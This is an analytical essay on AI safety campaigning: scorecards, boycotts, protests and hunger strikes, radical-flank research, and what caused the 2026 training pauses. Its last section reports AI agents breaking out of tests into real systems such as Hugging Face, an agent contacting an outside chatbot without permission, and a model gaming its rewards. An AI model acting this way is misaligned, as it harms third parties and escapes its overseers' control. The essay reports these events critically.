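A campaign against one company can make its rivals seem better. Scorecards address this by applying the same criteria to every company. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale where a B is worth 3 points and a C is worth 2.

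| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's score is so close to a boundary that the institute reports it as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The reviewers also rely mostly on what companies publish and can't verify it, so a company could raise its grade just by describing its work more fully. Nor is the institute a neutral examiner. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on building superintelligence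 until scientists agree it can be done safely. The reviewers include the head of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. These problems don't make the grades wrong, but they make it easier for a company to dismiss a bad one.

It is unclear whether the grades change what companies do, and a company that doesn't mind looking careless can ignore them. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but the institute itself connects the fuller frameworks with legal deadlines that were approaching in America and Europe. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey.

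The Midas Project, the small watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, keeps records rather than grading companies' overall safety. One of its trackers followed whether companies kept their Seoul pledges, and another logs changes to company policies, including unannounced ones. In June 2025, it and the Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and testimony about OpenAI's leadership and planned restructuring. The collection can't have caused OpenAI to agree that its nonprofit would keep control, because OpenAI had done so a month earlier. It could have helped the attorneys general who were still negotiating the terms, but nobody has shown that it did.

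Collections like this may be more useful when the law requires companies to keep their promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Breaking a purely voluntary pledge would at worst have embarrassed OpenAI, but violating SB 53 could also lead to a fine.

### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign asked customers to punish OpenAI directly. It grew rapidly at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the American military's main AI supplier. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

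Online posts about quitting ChatGPT drew tens of thousands of upvotes, but only about three dozen people came to a protest at OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The protesters objected to surveillance, data centres, billionaires and human extinction, among other things. At a larger march in London that week, the marchers a reporter asked hadn't been following the military dispute at all (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*).

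In the best-known measurement of lost users, Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. This doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT for good, since someone can delete the app and keep using the website. The organisers claimed 1.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only shared a message or signed up.

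OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $25 billion by the end of February, up from $21.4 billion two months earlier. If 500,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had cancelled and never returned, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year, or about 0.5% of that revenue. The company could easily afford this. It kept its Pentagon contract, but went back to ask for more safeguards after its first changes failed to reassure the public. Its reputation and the feelings of its staff probably mattered more than the cancellations.

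The boycott also exposed a problem Hirschman had described, in which dissatisfied customers just move between suppliers with the same fault. One protester had switched to Google's Gemini, and several preferred Anthropic's Claude. Google had its own Pentagon contract, and the American military was using Claude to help analyse data for strikes on Iran.

### Evidence from other industries

Research on older campaigns suggests that publicity often affects companies more than lost sales do. In a 2007 paper, Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price around the time of a protest with the price expected from the wider market's movements. The protests were associated with falls of up to about 1% relative to that expected price. The falls were larger when a protest got more coverage or was about issues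 affecting workers or customers, and smaller when the press had already written a lot about the company.

That last result is bad news for AI campaigners, because investors already read about Google every day and are unlikely to learn much from a protest by 60 people outside an office. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when QuitGPT began. Anthropic has had them since November 2026, so its critics can hope to worry shareholders, though those shareholders might be pleased if the company dropped an expensive precaution.

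King's 2008 study covered boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About a third of the targeted companies made some concession. They were more likely to do so when the boycott got a lot of coverage and when their sales or reputation had already declined. In early 2026, OpenAI was getting bad press, but its sales were not falling. The study leaves out the many campaigns that newspapers didn't report, so the true success rate is probably lower.

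Campaigns over cage-free eggs have the best record of getting companies to keep their promises. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023. The coalition runs many of these campaigns and relies heavily on companies' own reports, so the figure may be too high. It also excludes pledges due in 2025, including those that the American grocers Walmart and Kroger backed away from. Even so, the share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than 10% to about 40% in the decade to 2024, although state laws forced some of the increase.

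Cage-free egg pledges had advantages that most AI safety promises lack. Anyone with a company's purchasing records can count its cage-free eggs, the pledges set a target year, and a company that broke its pledge could expect another campaign. By contrast, the Seoul commitments let AI companies decide when outside evaluations were "appropriate" and set no deadline for publishing the results of model tests.

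### The dispute over criticising safety-minded companies

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to criticise the more careful companies in public. Those in favour say that if respected safety groups never object, legislators, recruits and customers may assume that Anthropic or Google DeepMind has the danger under control. Others think public attacks punish the firms that promise most, because a firm that makes no promises can't be criticised for breaking them. They also fear that critics will lose the access that lets them improve a company's plans.

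The Gemini case supports the first group. Google kept quiet about government testing until a public letter and a reporter's questions put pressure on it, and it published more with its next major model. Private requests might have achieved the same, but there is no sign that they did.

Some evidence also supports the worry that criticism punishes companies for making promises. TIME noted that when the parliamentarians wrote to Google, xAI had released no safety report for its Grok 4 model. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London, but campaigns over broken promises will tend to target companies that made promises. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. This would be a strong reason for critics to hold back if criticism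 had caused it, but the companies that explained themselves mostly pointed to competitors, and Google responded to criticism of its reports by disclosing more.

Scorecards reduce the problem because they also give low marks to companies that make no safety promises. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still ranked first and the companies without frameworks stayed near the bottom. Customers' move from ChatGPT to Claude suggests that they sometimes reward a refusal too.

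Public critics seem less likely to lose access to companies than people fear, at least when they have something to offer. METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk report in the summer and was still assessing the company in October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the institute's survey despite years of mediocre grades. PauseAI had little access to lose, though a volunteer there says that activists struggle to get frank conversations with company staff. The Midas Project fared worse, receiving a subpoena and having trouble getting insurance. These cases probably understate the problem, because there is no public trace of advisers who stay quiet to protect a relationship or of those whom companies stop inviting.

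Critics can limit the harm by making the same demands of every company. PauseAI could have sent its three demands to xAI on the same day, though xAI might well have ignored them.

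## Hunger strikes and blockades at AI company offices

Some activists think that letters and scorecards are far too mild a response to a technology that might kill everyone. Over the past two years, a few of them have blocked the doors of AI companies' offices, marched between the offices, or held hunger strikes outside. The companies have mostly ignored these protests. The protests' effect on everyone else, including more moderate campaigners, is harder to judge. A few people on the edges of the movement have turned to threats or violence.

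### Stop AI and the split with PauseAI

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, rejects both violence and lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, two activists who had been involved with it, wanted to use civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and peacefully to make a point. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The two activists founded Stop AI in 2024.

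In February 2025, Stop AI protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, demanding that the company shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence. Police arrested three people who had allegedly refused to leave the company's property. OpenAI had not commented when KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* appeared. By September, Reichstadter was awaiting trial for chaining the headquarters doors shut.

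A prosecution can bring a group like this publicity. That November, a member of Stop AI's defence team made national headlines by handing Sam Altman a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But courts can also bar protesters from a company's property. Reichstadter went to jail in early December for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises.

PauseAI's objection to lawbreaking is partly practical. Elmore wants "democratic change through democratic means", and her group meets members of Congress, who might not want to be seen with people arrested at OpenAI. It vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views. Lawful protest is also open to more people. An engineer on a work visa can join a march but would take a big risk by getting arrested. Stop AI's founders could reply that trespassing is minor compared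 with what they think the companies are doing, and that polite campaigning had not slowed anyone down.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left Amodei a letter asking for a meeting and said he would continue the strike until he got one.

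A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi soon fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days. Neither company had responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

A hunger strike shows that the striker is sincere, because hardly anyone would starve for a cause they didn't believe in. That interests journalists, and outlets including Business Insider and The Verge covered these strikes. A strike can also reach employees, who have to walk past the striker on their way to work. Reichstadter compared Anthropic to the biblical city of Sodom, which God would have spared for the sake of ten righteous people, and said he wanted to see if the company had ten people of integrity. There is no sign that anyone there resigned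 because of him.

Hunger strikes are less useful for forcing a decision. They put the most pressure on an authority that is responsible for keeping the striker alive, such as a prison. Anthropic had no such responsibility. Reichstadter had promised to continue until Amodei met him, so if Amodei never did, he would have to break his promise or die.

Trazzi asked for something easier to grant. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*, he wanted Demis Hassabis to commit publicly to not releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause. The promise would bind Google DeepMind only if its rivals agreed too, and Trazzi reasoned that if enough leaders made it publicly, they could coordinate. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". This is the closest any of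 the strikers came to a concession, but Hassabis said it to a journalist four months later, and an informal interview answer doesn't bind his company.

### Marches, arrests and another hunger strike

Trazzi then organised marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. The table below draws on Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* for March, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) for July, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) for September.

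| March | Estimated crowd | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2026 | "Nearly 200", according to Trazzi; between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer | Each chief executive should commit to pausing if every other major lab does |
| 11 July 2026 | About 400 | The same |
| 17 September 2026 | "Dozens" | A pause until there are stronger safeguards and international rules; a global treaty; a local AI state of emergency; staff should leave OpenAI and Anthropic |

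Trazzi called the March protest the biggest about AI safety in American history, which may be true, but there had been few such protests. A London march the month before, which PauseAI organised with a newer group, Pull the Plug, attracted about 300 people at its peak and 500 over the day by the organisers' count. The September march in San Francisco was on a Thursday, while the two earlier ones were on Saturdays, so its smaller turnout doesn't show that interest had fallen.

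As of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly answered the marchers' demands. By September, those demands had grown to include staff leaving the companies. A company can hardly agree to that, although it can agree to a conditional pause without giving anything up.

About three dozen people from two groups had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters by late morning on 19 November, the day the company listed on the stock market. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* reports that Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI called for a global ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026) reports that protesters from Stop AI sat down at the doors and that police arrested and cited four of them. About 30 others protested in New York over issues including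 surveillance and immigration enforcement.

Four days later, Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, began a hunger strike at Anthropic. By the third day, a second person had joined him. Callender wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI, spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two governments, and warn its users directly about its product. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* mentions no reply from Anthropic.

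Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike on 2 December, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). He said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to continue for more than 40 days, and he plans to go on to OpenAI afterwards. He has also asked Californians to phone Governor Newsom and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement. That may be his more realistic demand, because a governor answers to voters. Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

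Callender told Marketplace, for *Only in San Francisco* (2026), that he now crosses the road in front of moving cars because he thinks so little time is left that saving ten seconds is worth a tiny risk of death. Most people who share his fears don't live like this, perhaps because they are less certain than he is or doubt that a drastic protest would help.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. According to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, his friends alerted the police, and he had told one of them it was too late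 for nonviolence. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, though PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence. Stop AI says he also joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

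Critics used these events against the wider movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, told Goldman that there had been warning signs, and that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. She may be right about a few people, but Amodei has also signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so her argument applies to AI companies as well as protesters. It also has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

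Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent organising gives people an alternative to violence. Kirchner is a counterexample, since he helped found a nonviolent group and reportedly lost faith in its methods. But nobody can count the people who might have turned violent without such a group.

The attack on Altman's home doesn't seem to have kept people away from protests, since about twice as many marched in July as in March. But it did take up campaigners' time. When Elmore landed in Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration, she had to answer questions about a man she says had little to do with her group. Campaigners also can't control how strangers react. Transformer found that people in the AI world quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside that world seemed thrilled.

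### How radicals change opinions of moderates

The radical flank effect is the support that a movement's moderates gain or lose because of its radicals. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, or if officials deal with them to end a crisis the radicals created. It is negative if the public blames the whole movement, ordinary people stop taking part, or the authorities crack down on everyone.

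Chenoweth and Schock (2015) point out in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* that a group can be radical in its methods, in how much change it wants, or in its rhetoric and refusal to compromise. AI groups can be radical in one of these ways but not another. PauseAI makes a radical demand, a halt to frontier development, but uses lawful methods, while Stop AI is radical in both its demands and its methods.

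The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in 1984, after comparing the income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the cautious National Urban League to the much more radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. As militant groups emerged and riots broke out in the 1960s, white donors gave more to the moderates. A review of his book in Southern Changes notes that the income figures had many gaps, as Haines admitted. It is also hard to know what the donors would have done without the militants, and donations aren't the same as political success.

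Experiments can isolate the cause better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics differed between participants, then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a wider scale. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' answers varied.

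Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates. This weakens a common argument in AI policy, that calling for a complete ban makes modest regulation look sensible. The argument may still hold for legislators, who, unlike survey participants, bargain over a bill. In the animal rights experiment, the group also lost more support by making radical demands than by using radical tactics.

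The animal rights experiment provides little evidence about a sit-down protest, because its radical group combined several tactics. Its activists blocked traffic and office entrances, and some also advocated violence. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which the researchers admit may have strengthened the contrast.

The same effect appears in a survey about a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate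 Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate conference took place at the same time. The conference could explain the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth, but it less obviously explains the link between that support and awareness of Just Stop Oil. That awareness was not linked to greater support for climate policies. The survey also showed weak signs of polarisation, as people who already disliked moderate climate groups became a little less supportive of climate policy.

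Radical protests usually reduce support for the protesters but not for their cause. During an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, support for the group's protests fell to 18.1%, while support for climate policies did not fall, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two newer studies with similar results, in which disruption put people off the activists but didn't reduce support for the wider movement.

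The benefit to moderates isn't guaranteed either. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave participants invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, average support for a peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 when the article also described a violent group, compared with 3.36 when the other group was peaceful too. In an American experiment with 455 people, the averages were 3.83 and 3.56, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearer effect in the American experiment was that the violent group got less support when it appeared beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one. The peaceful group did gain support among Americans who were sympathetic to environmental causes.

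These studies all measure opinion. Chenoweth and Schock studied outcomes instead, in 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. The campaigns did no better when armed groups were fighting at the same time. Campaigns with violent allies often succeeded, but seldom because of those allies. The armed groups may have done indirect harm, because campaigns alongside them had fewer participants, and smaller campaigns were less likely to succeed. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, violence by people within the campaign looked worse than violence by outsiders.

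### Would AI campaigners benefit?

No published study appears to have tested the radical flank effect on AI activism, so any answer depends on how similar AI activism is to the movements that have been studied. The American experiment suggests that moderates gain most among people who already sympathise with the cause. The November exit poll showed that most American voters are already wary of AI, so in this respect the conditions look good for moderate AI groups.

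However, people can't compare moderates with radicals they have never heard of. About 92% of respondents in the Just Stop Oil survey had heard of the group, and a few sit-downs in San Francisco can't have made Stop AI nearly as famous. People must also be able to tell the groups apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have confusingly similar names, and journalists asked both about the attack on Altman's home. Social Change Lab suspects the effect works best in large movements where the difference between radicals and moderates is obvious. AI safety is a small movement in which the same people sometimes attend both groups' protests.

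Moderates in the Texas women's movement gained by publicly distancing themselves from radicals, according to research that Chenoweth and Schock review. PauseAI has also distanced itself from radicals by expelling Stop AI's founders and condemning violence. But a legislator who has never met either group may see PauseAI as the radical flank, because it wants to halt frontier AI, and see groups that ask for audits and published safety reports as the moderates. The experiments suggest that a radical demand made lawfully does little to help those groups.

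Violence is different because it could frighten people away from marches, and AI groups already have few marchers. A gain of two or three percentage points in public support would not make up for losing them. Company staff may also become less willing to talk to protesters after a threat against their offices. The armed campaigns that Chenoweth and Schock studied were very different from an attack by one man, so their findings are only a rough guide. Still, even leaving aside the harm to victims, nothing in this research gives AI campaigners a reason to want violent allies.

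Researchers could test the effect on AI fairly cheaply. They could describe PauseAI to a large sample of people, telling a random half about Stop AI's sit-downs first, and then compare the two halves' support for PauseAI. Another group could usefully read about a hunger strike, which none of these experiments appears to have covered. Callender is endangering only himself, so readers may sympathise with him more than with people who block a door, but he may also do less to make PauseAI look moderate by comparison.

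## Who or what caused the training pauses of summer 2026

No AI company promised the marchers and hunger strikers that it would pause. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for weeks, which was close to what many people had been asking for. The companies published enough dates to make this a useful case for learning how to assign credit.

### What happened between July and September

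In tests that spring and summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the live internet and broke into the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from the two companies' own posts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins checking its own tests and stops all its evaluations of hacking ability the same day |
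| 28 July | AI company staff publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its next model, Astra, may be a "Critical" hacking risk, and slows work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
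| 31 August | Anthropic reveals that it paused external hacking evaluations and some training |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |

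The August pauses covered only some AI training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release but continued other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic stopped only its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

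The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 867 of them named, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with it, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026).

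In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in the evaluators.

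Sam Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk backed the call but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was supportive, Trump refused to slow down, and a Chinese newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

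OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. The company said the trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came days later. In the White House Accord, which nobody can enforce in court, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

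Since October, the promise about evaluators has led only to OpenAI's narrower agreements of 16 November. Neither those agreements nor the accord limits how fast a company may improve its models. In November, Anthropic told investors that its research was accelerating, which suggests that the summer's pauses did not slow the company for long.

### Testing each possible cause

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events. A cause has to come before its effect. It should also leave traces, such as a memo or a sudden change of plan, and has to explain them better than other possible causes do. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, called a check that a true explanation must pass a "hoop test". For example, a letter that nobody had heard of until after a pause can't have caused it. Passing a hoop test proves little, since many things happen before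 a pause. In a "smoking-gun test", finding a memo that says "we are stopping because of the letter" would nearly settle the question, but the lack of one wouldn't rule the letter out.

The evidence is strongest for the incidents as a cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. That was five days before the letter appeared. By then, OpenAI had accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI later added that it had restricted what models could do in its research clusters immediately after the incident.

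However, the earliest Anthropic break-in happened in April and led to no halt at the time, because nobody had noticed it. Hugging Face reported the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Disclosure therefore deserves some of the credit that the incidents usually get for the pauses.

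**Internal rules and staff.** Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack alone does not explain why OpenAI slowed that model's development. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and on 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for the slowdown. This is good evidence that a written rule and the staff who ran the tests influenced OpenAI's decision.

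Anthropic had removed the promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February, so a rule is a less plausible explanation in its case. But the company had already slowed itself down twice that year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company threw away three days of training in February after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks a model practises on) for about a month. Both decisions came well before the letter, and they also had an ordinary business purpose, because a model that cheats at its tasks is less useful to customers.

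Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked in a post that Nolan quotes, "Pacing the frontier success story?" The dates make it unlikely that the letter caused the first restrictions in July, but they don't rule it out, because executives knew about the letter before the public did. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

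OpenAI restarted its large run once its new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and did not wait for any of the international tools the signatories wanted. This is some evidence that the letter did not prolong the pauses. The incidents also helped to produce the letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, introduced it in his newsletter with "After the warning shots come the pleas" (Clark). Because the incidents contributed to both the letter and the pauses, the two would have come close together even if neither affected the other.

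The title of OpenAI's August post used "pace", a word that appears often in the letter. OpenAI may have taken the word from the letter, or the word may have entered the letter through OpenAI, since the company had worked on it and Altman was already talking about the need to "pace" AI in July.

The case that the letter led to Amodei's essay is stronger. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic mentioned the letter and promised to say more within weeks about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. The essay followed 12 days later. But Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, so Amodei may have needed little persuading.

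The July march in San Francisco took place ten days before OpenAI's disclosure, so protest came early enough to be a possible cause of the pauses. But the companies' August announcements show little sign of its influence, because they were not the conditional promise that the marchers wanted. A smaller march on 17 September came about a week before OpenAI's second pause, but the agent's unauthorised contact on 20 September explains the timing of that pause much better.

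The American government had shown before the incidents that it could hold back AI models. June's export controls kept two Anthropic models offline for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). After seeing this, a company might slow down to avoid being ordered to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay. This is some evidence against a secret order, since an administration that had forced the delay could have taken credit for it.

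Other official pressure came too late to explain the first stops. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026) cited the incidents and called for mandatory rules on 4 August. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) also cited the incidents, and was published on 3 September, after OpenAI had restarted its run.

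Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that a listing and strong competition would normally push a company to go faster. But investors also dislike a company whose software breaks into other firms, and continuing the same tests after discovering the break-ins would have been hard to defend in court. Legal risk is therefore partly how the incidents led to the pauses, and not really a competing explanation.

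The pauses may also have been affordable. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of a day's revenue at the rate OpenAI was earning in February. The delay to research presumably cost far more. OpenAI called the cost of its new security "great" but didn't give a number.

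Commercial motives are a more plausible explanation for the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader can gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But a leader that slows down also gives its rivals time to catch up, and Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let in people who might embarrass it.

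### What the companies' explanations are worth

Neither company said the letter had made it pause. As an illustration, suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that the letter was decisive, meaning that the August pauses would not have happened, or would have been much shorter, without it. Suppose also that the chance of the companies citing the incidents and their models' abilities but not the letter was 20% if the letter was decisive and 60% if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader should then lower their estimate from 30% to about 13%.

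new probability = (0.30 × 0.2) ÷ (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.06 ÷ 0.48 = 0.125

The estimated chance that the letter was decisive is therefore 12.5%. This assumes that the explanations were three times as likely if the letter wasn't decisive. If companies usually hide the influence of pressure, 20% is too low for the chance that they would give these explanations after a decisive letter. Raising that figure to 50% would make the result about 26%, and the explanations would barely change the reader's original estimate.

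There are good reasons to suspect that companies do this. Executives like to present a pause as their own good judgement, and admitting that a staff petition had worked would encourage another. A company facing lawsuits and a stock market listing will also have lawyers check its stated reasons. The bias may be weaker than usual here, because both companies had endorsed the letter and could have earned some goodwill by crediting it.

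The two companies' explanations are also not independent evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incentives, and Anthropic could read OpenAI's explanation almost two weeks before publishing its own. It would therefore be a mistake to update twice with the original numbers, which would bring the probability below 5%.

### Why credit is so hard to assign

*Several causes can each be enough.* If Hugging Face had never been attacked, OpenAI would still have needed stronger safeguards on Astra under its own framework. If Astra had been poor at hacking, the attack would still have forced OpenAI to secure its systems. If a cause is something without which OpenAI would not have slowed down, then neither counts, and the slowdown seems to have no cause. Some legal scholars therefore count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of any set of conditions that was enough to produce the result.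 Both the attack and Astra's hacking ability pass that test. But campaigners deciding where to spend money need to know how much sooner, longer or stricter their work made the pause.

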